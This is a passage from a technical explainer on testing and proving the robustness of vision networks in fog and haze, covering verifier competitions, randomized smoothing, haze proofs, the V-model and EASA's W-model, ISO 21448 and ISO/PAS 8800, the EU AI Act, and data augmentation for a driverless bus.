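An ordinary CIFAR-10 network reaches about 96% in the nominal test. Guaranteeing its answers against changes of eight steps would therefore result in roughly ten times as many errors on clean images. Fog can change pixels by far more than eight steps. With a visibility of 150 metres, the dark coat in the earlier example, seen from 50 metres away, brightens from 50 to about 145, a change of 95 steps.

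### Can the verifier be wrong?

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, on a set of problems designed to expose faulty verifiers with counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. Another tool, Agate, did so 955 times because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

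Some faulty proofs may go unnoticed. On the Vision Transformer problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 statements, while no other tool reported more than 123. The organisers could penalise a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample, and most images with known counterexamples had been removed from this set. ACT also lost points for ten answers on other problems, so its 200 reported proofs need independent confirmation.

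SobolBox uses sampling in place of proof. It samples inputs, searches further around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a statement holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On 21 problems about networks that generate road images, the organisers accepted 19 of its answers and rejected two.

Rounding is another difficulty because many verifiers' proofs apply to exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds the result of each step. A score very close to zero may therefore have a different sign in the vehicle than in the proof. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every tool to write its proofs in a form that another program can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the tool. Developers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI programming assistant, Claude Code, and it solved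 3,108 problems without a recorded error.

### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a different approach called randomized smoothing, which works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It adds different Gaussian noise to each of many copies of an image, and the network classifies them all. The most common answer becomes the output of a new, "smoothed" model.

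Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The smoothed model's answer can't change as long as the total length of the change to the image is below this radius:

R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, as in the formula for the distance to the nearest error, and the reasoning is similar. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the answers, and moving the image a distance r towards it lowers the first probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/s) and raises the second to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/s). The two are equal when r = R, and for any smaller r the original answer is still the most common.

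With s = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. A change of that length, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, alters each one by 0.58/√150,528 ≈ 0.0015, or 0.38 of a brightness step. The change to the coat in fog is about 250 times larger.

The guarantee is also statistical, because the probabilities are estimated from a sample of noisy copies. If all 1,000 copies get the same answer, then by the rule of 3/n, p₁ is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.69. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 1.0. The calculation may overstate the radius for up to 5% of images.

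The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so a vehicle that runs the original network once per image gets no benefit from it. If the smoothed model uses 1,000 copies of each image and the camera takes ten images a second, the vehicle would have to classify 10,000 images a second. The network also has to recognise objects under heavy noise, which usually means training it on noise. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, such training made a network less accurate in fog.

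### Proofs about haze and camera movement

Limits on each pixel describe weather poorly, so a verifier can instead use a formula based on a physical quantity. For brightness, the formula could add one number to every pixel. Rotation is harder because each pixel moves along a curve and its value mixes with those of its neighbours.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, did this for haze. Their formula blends every pixel x with a haze colour C:

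x′ = (1 − h)x + hC, with h between 0 (no haze) and 1 (nothing but haze)

The whole image now depends on a single unknown, h. In the two-pixel example with mid-grey haze (C = 0.5), x₁ becomes 0.8 − 0.3h and x₂ becomes 0.3 + 0.2h. The score is then 0.5 − 0.4h, which is at least 0.1 for any amount of haze. This result covers haze that changes x₁ by as much as 0.3, although some arbitrary changes of that size would alter the answer.

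Paterson and colleagues tested two small networks that read speed limits from 32 × 32 images of German signs. For 30 images, they computed how much haze each network tolerated before it failed, and compared this with the usual measure, a limit on how much each pixel can change. On one image, the second network tolerated pixel changes three times as large as the first did (0.006 against 0.002) but less haze (0.525 against 0.623). On another, the pixel limits were equal, but one network tolerated twice as much haze. A proof that a network tolerates small pixel changes is therefore poor evidence that it tolerates haze.

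For all 30 images, the proof gave the same haze limit as a quick search that tested a few strengths. The proofs added certainty but found no failures that testing had missed. When only one quantity varies, a tester can try closely spaced values, so proofs have less of an advantage than they do for arbitrary pixel changes. The two networks used for the proofs had the lowest nominal accuracy of the six in the study, at 82% and 85%. The two most accurate networks, at over 98%, were only tested.

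A haze proof can also succeed because the model's answer for a featureless image happens to be the right one. In the two-pixel example, full haze turns both pixels the same grey, and the model still answers "pedestrian". Paterson and colleagues found the same fault in their two best networks, which classified a plain haze-coloured square as a particular speed limit, so signs with that limit seemed almost immune to haze. A haze requirement should cover only densities at which people can still read the sign.

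Their formula also describes only flat haze. With a depth map, a verifier could in principle use the fog formula instead, with density as the only unknown. Each pixel's value would then follow a curve as density changes, and the verifier would have to enclose that curve between straight lines.

Proofs also exist for camera movement, but so far only for very small movements. In a VNN-COMP problem set called MetaRoom, a camera looks at objects in a room and moves or turns slightly. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems, 93 of them with proofs. Movements were typically limited to a hundredth of a millimetre, which a shuttle travelling at 5 metres a second covers in two millionths of a second, and turns to 0.00025 degrees.

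If nobody has a formula for a condition, a second network can learn to produce it. One VNN-COMP problem set joins a handwriting classifier to a network that slants the digits, and several tools solved all 72 problems. The same approach might work for fog, but the proof would cover only the fog that the second network can produce, and real fog may look different.

### Proofs about the whole braking system

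A proof about one image doesn't show whether a vehicle will stop in time. VNN-COMP checks networks on their own. A related competition, ARCH-COMP, checks networks that control a moving system, as Sasaki explains in its 2026 report. If that system relies on a camera, the proof would need a description of every image the vehicle might see as it moves.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, avoid this by measuring how often the detector works and proving the rest. In their example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only in time steps when its detector reports the obstacle. The car must not come within 5 metres of it. The method has four steps:

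1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example 0–10 metres, 10–20 metres and so on.
2. For each bin, use recorded detections to compute a confidence interval for the probability that the detector finds the obstacle.
3. Widen each interval, because the probability also changes within a bin. A curve fitted to all the data shows by how much.
4. Give the intervals and the equations for the car's motion to a program called a model checker, which computes the lowest and highest probability that the car stops in time.

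The model is conservative if the lowest probability is no higher than the true one.

Narrower bins contain fewer recordings, so their confidence intervals start out wider, but they need less widening to account for how the detection probability changes within the bin. In the first case study, a formula replaces the detector, so the true probabilities are known: 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. Suppose a tester has 500 recordings between these distances, half of them detections, and wants 95% confidence for five such bins together. Each bin then needs 99% confidence, which gives an interval of about 44% to 56%. Widening it on each side by 24 points, the difference between the two true probabilities, makes it 20% to 80%. With 2-metre bins of 100 recordings each, the interval around 35 metres starts at about 34% to 66% but needs only 5 more points on each side, which gives a more useful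 interval of 29% to 71%.

For a car that starts 50 metres away at 20 metres a second, the range that Cleaveland and colleagues computed contained the true safety probability at every bin width they tried. Without the widening step, the range contained it only when the bins were very narrow. Their second case study used a real detector, YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA. They report that their models were conservative in practice and that simpler models were not.

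The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve captures how much the detection probability varies within a bin. The paper does not prove this assumption but reports that it largely held in the case studies.

The method also assumes that the probability of detection at each time step depends only on the state of the car, such as its distance, and not on earlier misses. Misses in fog tend to come in a row, so a model built from recordings in mixed weather would overstate the car's safety in fog. Engineers could avoid this by building a separate model for each range of visibility, with enough recordings for each.

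### What proofs leave to testing

Proofs come closest to replacing tests when the inputs are a few physical quantities. One VNN-COMP problem set concerns ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can write a requirement for a whole range of encounters without collecting examples. The three best tools solved all 186 problems in the set.

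Nobody can write such a range for "every image with a pedestrian in it", so a proof about a vision network starts from photographs that someone chose. If the shuttle's engineers had 1,000 photographs of pedestrians and proved the detector robust to a range of fog densities on 990 of them, they would no longer have to test each of those 990 at 41 densities. But the 1,000 photographs would still be a sample, with the same limits as before. For example, if none showed a child in a raincoat, the proofs would not cover children in raincoats.

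Engineers also still have to choose which conditions a proof covers. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, sets out how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Proofs from these methods can help verify a written requirement, but they can't show that the requirement omits a condition such as condensation on the lens.

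## Where in the development life cycle does robustness testing belong?

Tests and proofs can't reveal a condition that is missing from the requirements, so robustness work has to begin when engineers write them. It continues for as long as the vehicle is in service. Engineers of safety-critical systems usually organise this work with the V-model, which pairs each level of requirements with a level of testing.

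### The V-model

Suppose the shuttle's operator adds a faster route, served by a driverless bus that travels at 40 km/h. Engineers work down the left side of the V, breaking the purpose of the bus into smaller and more exact requirements. They build the parts at the bottom, then work up the right side, testing first the parts and finally the whole bus, each against the requirement at the same height on the left.

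| Level | Requirement (left side) | Test (right side) |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Carry passengers along the route without hitting anyone | Drives on the route, in the conditions that occur there |
| Vehicle | Stop before reaching a pedestrian in the lane | Track tests with a dummy |
| Perception system | Report the pedestrian 50 metres away | Tests of the camera, detector and tracking software together |
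| Component | Calculate the distance to a detected person to within 2 metres | Tests of that program alone |

The tests in the lower three rows are verification. The drives in the top row and the check of the left side against the actual route are validation.

Engineers plan each test when they write the requirement it checks. An engineer planning a test for "report the pedestrian 50 metres away" will soon ask what weather the requirement covers.

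In conventional software, requirements can be traced to single lines of code. If a distance calculation is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty line, correct it, and usually show which other parts of the program the correction affects.

### Why learned components strain it

A neural network learns to recognise a pedestrian in fog from its training images, so no programmer writes that part of it. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, warned other aviation authorities that such learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down level by level.

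Although a reviewer can check the 50-metre requirement against the bus's stopping distance, they can't check that the network's weights follow from that requirement. The training images partly replace the missing design. If they show no pedestrians in fog, the team has in effect left the detector's behaviour in fog unspecified, even if a written requirement covers it.

Repairs are also harder to contain. Training on more foggy images changes weights throughout the network, and improving performance in one condition can worsen it in another. For example, training with noise made networks worse in fog. After each repair, testers have to repeat the tests the detector had already passed.

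A conventional program often treats all inputs between two limits the same way, so testers can choose a few inputs on either side of each limit. Testers lose this shortcut with a neural network, which has no such limits in its code and may not give its worst results at the extremes, as with the vision-language models under mild frosted-glass blur.

### Two Vs make a W

EASA adapted the V-model to machine learning in Issue 02 of its concept paper on the subject (2024). The result has the shape of a W because the company applying for approval tests the model twice, once after training and once after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. The process has nine stages:

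1. **Requirements.** The applicant writes the safety and functional requirements, and defines the ODD as a set of parameters with ranges. These can include properties of the image, such as contrast or blur from a vibrating camera. The applicant also sets requirements for the data.
2. **Data management.** The applicant collects, labels and prepares the data, checks that they cover the ODD, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
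3. **Learning process management.** Before training, the applicant chooses the type of model and the training method, and sets acceptable levels of robustness.
4. **Training.** Developers train versions of the model and compare them on the validation set.
5. **Learning process verification.** The applicant measures the trained model's performance on the test set and checks its robustness.
6. **Implementation.** Engineers convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft.
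7. **Verification and integration of the converted model.** The applicant repeats the performance and robustness tests, then tests the model together with the sensors and the rest of its subsystem.
8. **Verification of the verification.** The applicant confirms that the earlier checks are complete and that the test data cover the whole ODD.
9. **Verification of the requirements.** The applicant tests the component in the complete system against the requirements from the first stage.

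Four EASA objectives specifically address robustness. LM-12 and LM-13 apply to the trained model, and IMP-09 and IMP-10 repeat them for the converted model. LM-12 and IMP-09 cover stability under ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, throughout the ODD. LM-13 and IMP-10 cover adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, and out-of-distribution inputs. For the trained model, EASA adds deliberate attacks. It also expects the applicant to evaluate performance over every pair of ODD parameters, as in pairwise testing.

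EASA warns that if developers respond to a failed test by changing the data or the training settings, they may need a new, independent test set. Suppose a detector misses 6% of pedestrians, and the test allows at most three misses in 100. The detector has a 14% chance of passing by luck. If the developers retrain it ten times without improving it, and the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 79%. Results on the same 100 pedestrians would be partly alike, so the chance would be lower, but it would still rise with every attempt.

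Another objective, LM-04, requires a limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in development. EASA gives a formula from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(v × ln(2n/v) + ln(1/q)) / n]

Here n is the number of training images, and q is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The VC dimension v measures how flexible the type of model is, as the largest number of examples it could fit whatever their labels. With v = 1 million, n = 100 million and q = 5%, the limit is 23 percentage points, so a model with a 1% error rate in training might have an error rate as high as 24% in operation. EASA accepts that for neural networks such limits are often too wide to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

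A separate test set of 10,000 independent images gives a much narrower limit, 1.2 points, by the standard formula √[ln(1/q)/(2n)]. But both limits hold only if the images in operation come from the same source as those in the sample, so neither applies in fog if the sample contains no foggy images.

The applicant therefore has to show that the data cover the ODD, and this coverage is hard to measure. In *MLEAP* (2024), the summary of a two-year research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report that no method they tried was sufficient by itself. Every method gave somewhat vague information that an expert had to interpret.

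### One fog requirement, from hazard to monitoring

The same stages suit a road vehicle. An example requirement for the new bus is "detect pedestrians at 50 metres in fog of 150 metres visibility".

The hazard analysis supplies the 50 metres. Suppose the software needs one second to confirm a pedestrian over several frames and the brakes need another second to respond. On a wet road with a friction of 0.25, the earlier formula gives a stopping distance of:

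40 × 2 / 3.6 + 40² / (250 × 0.25) = 22 + 26 = 48 metres

The minimum visibility of 150 metres comes from the ODD. At that visibility, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 37% of their contrast. If weather records show that fog on the route is often thicker, the operator can cancel those trips or slow the bus down. At 25 km/h the bus can stop within 24 metres, and a pedestrian at that distance keeps 38% of their contrast even when visibility is 75 metres. The slower bus could therefore operate at half the minimum visibility with about the same contrast for the detector, as long as it can measure the fog and slow down in time.

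The sentence still lacks a success rate and a time of day. The engineers might choose 99% of encounters in daylight. The table shows the evidence they would then collect.

| Stage | Evidence | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The stopping-distance calculation, with its assumptions | Validation of the requirement |
| ODD | Weather records, and a tested way to measure visibility | Validation of the requirement |
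| Data collection | Number of foggy mornings and of different pedestrians, by distance and visibility | Verification of the data |
| Training | Recall at several visibilities for each version of the detector | Neither, since developers use it to choose a version |
| Independent test | Recall at 50 metres on mornings the developers have not used | Verification |
| Integration | The same test with the bus's camera and computer, and the delay from image to braking | Verification |
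| Vehicle validation | Stops for a dummy in fog, and supervised drives on the route | Verification on the track, validation on the route |
| Release | A signed decision naming the software, camera, ODD and known weaknesses | Review of both |
| Monitoring | Distance at first detection in fog, late braking and interventions | Continued validation |

The independent test determines how much data the team has to collect. Showing a success rate of 99% with 95% confidence takes about 300 encounters without a miss. If the team can stage ten sufficiently different encounters on a foggy morning, it needs 30 such mornings for the test alone, and more for training. The team might replace some of these mornings with artificial fog, after checking that the detector responds the same way to artificial and real fog. It must still put all the frames from a morning in either the training set or the test set,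 because splitting them between the two would make the detector look better than it is.

Integration can break a requirement that the detector met when tested alone. Suppose the software waits for ten detections before it brakes, and it processes ten frames a second on the developers' computer but only five on the bus. Confirmation now takes two seconds instead of one, so the bus travels another 11 metres before braking and its stopping distance rises from 48 metres to 59. The detector still finds pedestrians at 50 metres, but the bus can no longer stop before reaching them.

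Driving the route can reveal people the requirement left out, such as someone sitting on the kerb at a bus stop. It can also show that the windscreen mists up when passengers get on in wet coats.

The detector's log does not record the pedestrians it misses, so the operator needs a second source for monitoring, such as a radar or people who review a random sample of foggy video. A gradual fall in the distance at which the detector first finds pedestrians may point to a dirty or ageing lens before anyone gets hurt.

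### If fog is tested last

Suppose the team doesn't test in fog until the bus is complete, and finds in November that the detector misses one pedestrian in five at 50 metres. The cause could be the camera, the image compression, the training data or the conversion of the detector. Earlier tests would have distinguished between these, but now the engineers have to take the system apart to find the cause.

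A repair may need more foggy images, and the fog season may be over by the time the team has labelled them and retrained the detector. A new camera could make much of the existing data less useful. Dropping fog from the ODD is cheaper, but the operator may already have promised a service that runs all autumn. Under that pressure, a team can easily convince itself that a lower pass mark is acceptable.

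Robustness testing left until late in development may never be done. NHTSA is still asking Tesla for its software's detection distances in fog, years after customers began using it in those conditions.

The complete bus still needs testing after the early tests, because only it has the real windscreen, vibration, headlamps and wipers. Any surprises at that stage should come from how the parts work together, since the team should already know what the detector can do in fog.

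### What a change can invalidate

A robustness test result applies only to the model, camera and ODD that were tested. Retraining changes the model even when the program and data stay the same, as with the 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. A retrained detector therefore needs the full set of robustness tests. If it is then converted to a form that rounds its numbers, the converted version needs the same tests on the target computer.

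When the camera changes, testers need images from the new one. The old test set came from the old camera, so rerunning it would give the same detector outputs as before. Testers need at least enough new images to show that the two cameras produce similar noise, sharpness and contrast in fog.

A change of ODD can alter the vision requirement even if the images stay the same. If the operator raises the speed from 40 to 50 km/h, the stopping distance grows from 48 to 68 metres, so the old test at 50 metres no longer covers the hazard. At a visibility of 150 metres, a pedestrian 68 metres away keeps 26% of their contrast, compared with 37% at 50 metres, and also looks smaller.

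For this kind of reuse, EASA's objective RU-01 says the applicant must first assess whether the existing model's intended behaviour, ODD and required performance match those of the new system. EASA also rules out, for now, models that keep learning in operation, because they would keep changing after they were tested. The agency told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that learning is to happen offline and updates are to go through a controlled and documented process.

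### Hazards without a fault

For road vehicles, the older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A bus that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog may have no such fault. ISO 21448 (2022), on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise because a system, though working as built, isn't good enough for the situation.

The standard separates a functional insufficiency from the condition that triggers it. For the bus, the insufficiency is that the detector misses people when contrast is low, and fog is a triggering condition. Low sun or a dirty windscreen could trigger the same insufficiency. Engineers who record only "fails in fog" may fix the failure in fog but not under the other conditions.

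ISO 21448 also distinguishes between known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers can test a known one, such as fog at 150 metres, directly. To find unknown ones, they need varied driving and a search for surprises. The aim is to make the remaining risk from both acceptably small. The standard doesn't assume that the team can find every scenario.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. Developers must trace each AI safety requirement to a vehicle requirement or to a possible cause of failure. They must test AI components both alone and in the integrated system, and every test case needs pass and fail criteria. If the AI meets its requirements in only part of its input space, they must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. A detector that works only when visibility is at least 200 metres could still be usable, but only if the vehicle team knows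 about the limit and restricts the bus to those conditions.

### A worked example with stop signs

BSI published an example of how to apply ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a detector for stop signs from the safety requirements to a test in haze. The vehicle analysis leads to three requirements:

- The detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
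- Where there is no sign, it must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The second requirement shows why requirements need validation. Read literally, it allows false detections in 99% of frames. Hawkins presumably means that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames. Even then, at 30 frames a second, the detector could report a false sign about every three seconds, and later software would have to filter out these false reports.

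Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one, that the detector must achieve an mAP of at least 0.90. A further requirement is that the detector must keep this score across six conditions: rain, fog, angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign.

The combined score is convenient but can hide a failure. A detector that makes no false detections and misses 10% of signs can have an average precision of 0.90, although the first requirement allows it to miss only 5%. Hawkins writes that developers must justify the threshold against all three requirements. Here, testing directly whether the detector finds at least 95% of signs would be simpler and safer.

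The data requirements call for samples of every viable combination of the six conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the other three have three, which makes 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, an average of about 1,200 per class. Even if many combinations can't occur, most of the rest could have only a handful of images of stop signs. Hawkins reports that there are too few images of heavy rain. The team fills the gaps with artificial images, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. People check a random sample of the generated images.

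The vehicle will drive in Britain, but the images come from German roads and a different camera. The team removes signs that Britain doesn't use and accepts the camera because it has the same resolution as the vehicle's and comparable performance. Writing this reasoning down is useful because a reviewer can then question it. For instance, equal resolution doesn't show that the two cameras have similar noise in low light.

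Developers train many versions of a YOLO detector, starting from one made for an autonomous truck. They keep the versions that meet both requirements on an internal test set and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People who took no part in development then create the verification set. They add images at the extremes of each condition and combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

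Fog is the main concern, and Hawkins wants the detector to perform at least as well in fog as a competent driver. The team tests this with DeepCert, the method for haze proofs described earlier, and finds that the chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze strength of 0.5.

That result doesn't show whether the fog requirement is met, because Hawkins gives no results for human drivers and doesn't say which haze strength counts as "high" fog. If the haze follows DeepCert's formula, a strength of 0.5 halves the contrast of everything in the picture, regardless of distance. Real fog halves the contrast of a sign 80 metres away when visibility is about 350 metres, but visibility must fall to about 87 metres to do the same to a sign 20 metres away. The test therefore corresponds to much thinner fog for distant signs, where the vehicle most needs early detection, than for near ones.

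Hawkins presents the example as a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat. Poor test results might lead the team to collect more data or to agree with the vehicle's engineers on how much fog the vehicle may drive in. The example also ends with tests of the detector, so it includes no evidence that the vehicle would stop.

### Which of these texts are binding?

The two ISO documents are voluntary, so their "shall" requirements bind only companies that claim to follow them or whose customers or regulators require them to. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard does.

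EASA's concept paper is also guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. But the agency can refer to it when approving a particular aircraft, so an applicant can't safely ignore it. EASA (2026) has since published a proposed Issue 03, which adds further AI techniques and more automated systems. Comments were due by August 12, 2026.

EASA is also turning this guidance into formal rules. On November 10, 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, which is not yet binding. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on September 10 that the comment period had ended in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*,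 lists 17 sets of rules to amend and is based on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so the robustness objectives may well reappear in those rules.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in the environment they operate in. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metric they used to measure it.

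These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law.

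The AI Act leaves the bus and aircraft to the laws of their own sectors, so neither date makes Article 15 apply directly to them. Instead, the Act amends those laws to require the European Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes new detailed rules. Article 108 makes this change for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the chapter that contains Article 15. The bus's manufacturer already needs approval under EU vehicle law, whatever the AI Act's timetable.

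### Requirements without numbers

All these texts call for robustness in some form, but none sets a numerical limit, such as how many pedestrians a detector may miss in fog. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level. ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass and fail criteria but doesn't supply them, and under EASA's objective LM-02 the applicant sets the acceptable levels.

A manufacturer can choose a test that its detector will pass. One company might test with a flat haze filter and report an average over all objects, while another photographs people 50 metres away in measured fog. Both could claim to have tested robustness in fog, but a buyer couldn't compare their results, and the company that ran the harder test might look worse.

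People usually reply that the right threshold depends on the use, and EASA gives this as its reason for leaving the levels to the applicant. The bus needs to find pedestrians at 48 metres when it travels at 40 km/h and at 68 metres at 50 km/h. A camera that warns pilots of no-entry signs can miss more than one that brakes a driverless vehicle. A single threshold for all these uses would be too strict for some and dangerously lenient for others.

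That is a good reason not to fix one threshold, but it doesn't justify leaving the test methods open. A regulator could require every manufacturer to give fog as visibility in metres, count separate encounters rather than frames, report each condition separately, and test with the camera and computer the vehicle will use. It could also fix the rule for calculating the threshold, for example that the detector must find a pedestrian while the vehicle is still farther away than its stopping distance on a wet road. The threshold would still differ between vehicles, but manufacturers could no longer choose it freely. Article 15 allows for common methods, since it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

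## What should follow from a failed robustness test?

Suppose the bus's detector misses 30 of 300 pedestrians at 50 metres when visibility is 150 metres. The requirement allows it to miss 1%, so it fails. The engineers can retrain the detector, change the sensors, narrow the ODD, or have the bus recognise fog during a trip and slow down or stop. To choose, they need to know why the detector missed those 30 people, and they can start by showing the images to human viewers.

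If viewers can find the pedestrian in 20 of the 30 images, a better-trained detector might too. If nobody can see the pedestrian in the other ten, perhaps because droplets cover that part of the lens, retraining alone is unlikely to be enough. A detector that found all 20 would still miss ten pedestrians in 300, or 3.3%.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The image shows the pedestrian, but the detector misses them | Results in other conditions may get worse |
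| Change the sensors | The image doesn't contain enough information | Bad weather may affect the new sensor too |
| Narrow the ODD | The operator can measure the condition and do without those trips | The bus must still recognise the limit |
| Detect the condition and fall back | The condition can begin during a trip | False alarms and late warnings |

### Retraining on altered images

Developers often retrain with augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed a recipe with five steps:

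1. Make three copies of a photograph. Apply between one and three randomly chosen operations to each, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
2. Mix the three results using random weights that add up to 1. If one pixel has the values 100, 140 and 60 in the three copies and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mixed value is 104.
3. Blend the mixture with the original, again with a random weight. If the original pixel is 120 and its weight is 0.6, the final value is about 114. This keeps the picture recognisable.
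4. Repeat the first three steps to make a second altered version.
5. Train the network to label the original correctly and to give similar answers for all three versions.

For the last step, the training program minimises this sum:

error on the original + w × JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the original and the two altered versions, and w is a fixed weight. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the three differ, and is zero when they are identical. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 90%, 60% and 30%, with "no pedestrian" as the only other answer, JS is about 0.14.

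Training with AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4. The improvement in fog was smaller, from 75 to 67. On small images, a network's average error under corruption fell from 26.9% to 13.1% with mixing alone, and to 11.2% when the Jensen-Shannon consistency loss was added.

Yang and colleagues turned their 2026 study of stable features into a training method. Early in training, the method finds the half of the filters in the network's first stage whose outputs change least when the image is altered. It replaces the other half with rearranged copies of the stable half, and training then continues as usual. The method lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4 and raised YOLOv5s's mAP on corrupted images from 19.9 to 22.1.

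The gains were less consistent when Yang and colleagues tested six segmentation models on real photographs taken in fog, in rain, in snow and at night. Average scores changed by no more than 0.3 points for four of the models and rose by 1.6 and 3.8 points for the other two. In fog alone, five of the six improved, by 0.8 to 3.8 points. A team whose system fails in fog might therefore find the method worth trying, but two of the models got worse at night.

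### Why the test corruptions must stay out of training

The usual definition of corruption robustness, as Wang and colleagues state it, requires training data that contain none of the corruptions in the test. If the bus's engineers train on the same artificial noise, blur and snow they test with, the score will probably rise. But it will no longer be evidence of how the detector handles corruptions they didn't anticipate, because training on one kind of noise often doesn't help with another.

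Leaving the exact test corruptions out of training may not be enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on images altered in various ways, but never with motion blur. Networks trained on overlaid copies of shifted or rotated images still did much better under motion blur, because several shifted copies overlaid look like blur. Training on colour changes gave no such benefit.

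They then compared 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For each combination, they used a neural network's features to measure how closely the most similar altered images matched each test corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a closer match correlated with lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). When they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, errors under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

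To see how much of the improvement carries over, Mintun and colleagues built a second test from ten corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles and a checkerboard. They chose severities at which an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error rate on both tests. The table shows percent error.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
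| Patches of Gaussian noise | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment | 41.0 | 48.3 |

AugMix and patches of noise improve results equally on ImageNet-C. On corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, AugMix keeps more than half of its improvement, while patches of noise keep only about an eighth. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend tuning a method on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar set, just as developers already use separate images for tuning and testing.

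In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept five corruptions out of training. Their method extends driving systems that combine the views of six cameras into a map seen from above. It predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's movement, then corrects the prediction using the current images. They trained it on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of deliberate attack, and held out snow, darkness, noise, failed cameras and a third kind of attack.

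The camera-only system BEVFormer had a detection score of 51.8 on clean images. The addition raised its score from 33.8 to 51.1 under the training corruptions and from 27.9 to 50.8 under the held-out ones. But several of the held-out corruptions resemble the training ones. The programs for brightness and darkness both multiply the pixel values by a constant, and lost frames and failed cameras both remove some of the six views. Noise is the clearest exception, and the score under noise also recovered, to 50.9.

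The size of the recovery is also a reason for caution. With BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar (a laser scanner), the improved system scored slightly higher in fog than on clean images (72.0 against 71.7). The method probably relies heavily on its memory of earlier frames, which can't contain someone who has just stepped into the road. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't predict sudden events and rely on the current images to show them. If the system missed such an event, its average score over all objects would barely change.

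The bus's engineers can still train the detector on fog, as long as they reserve images from some foggy mornings for the test. They also need a separate test set with types of corruption that weren't in the training data, to learn how the detector handles unfamiliar conditions.

### Does robustness cost nominal accuracy?

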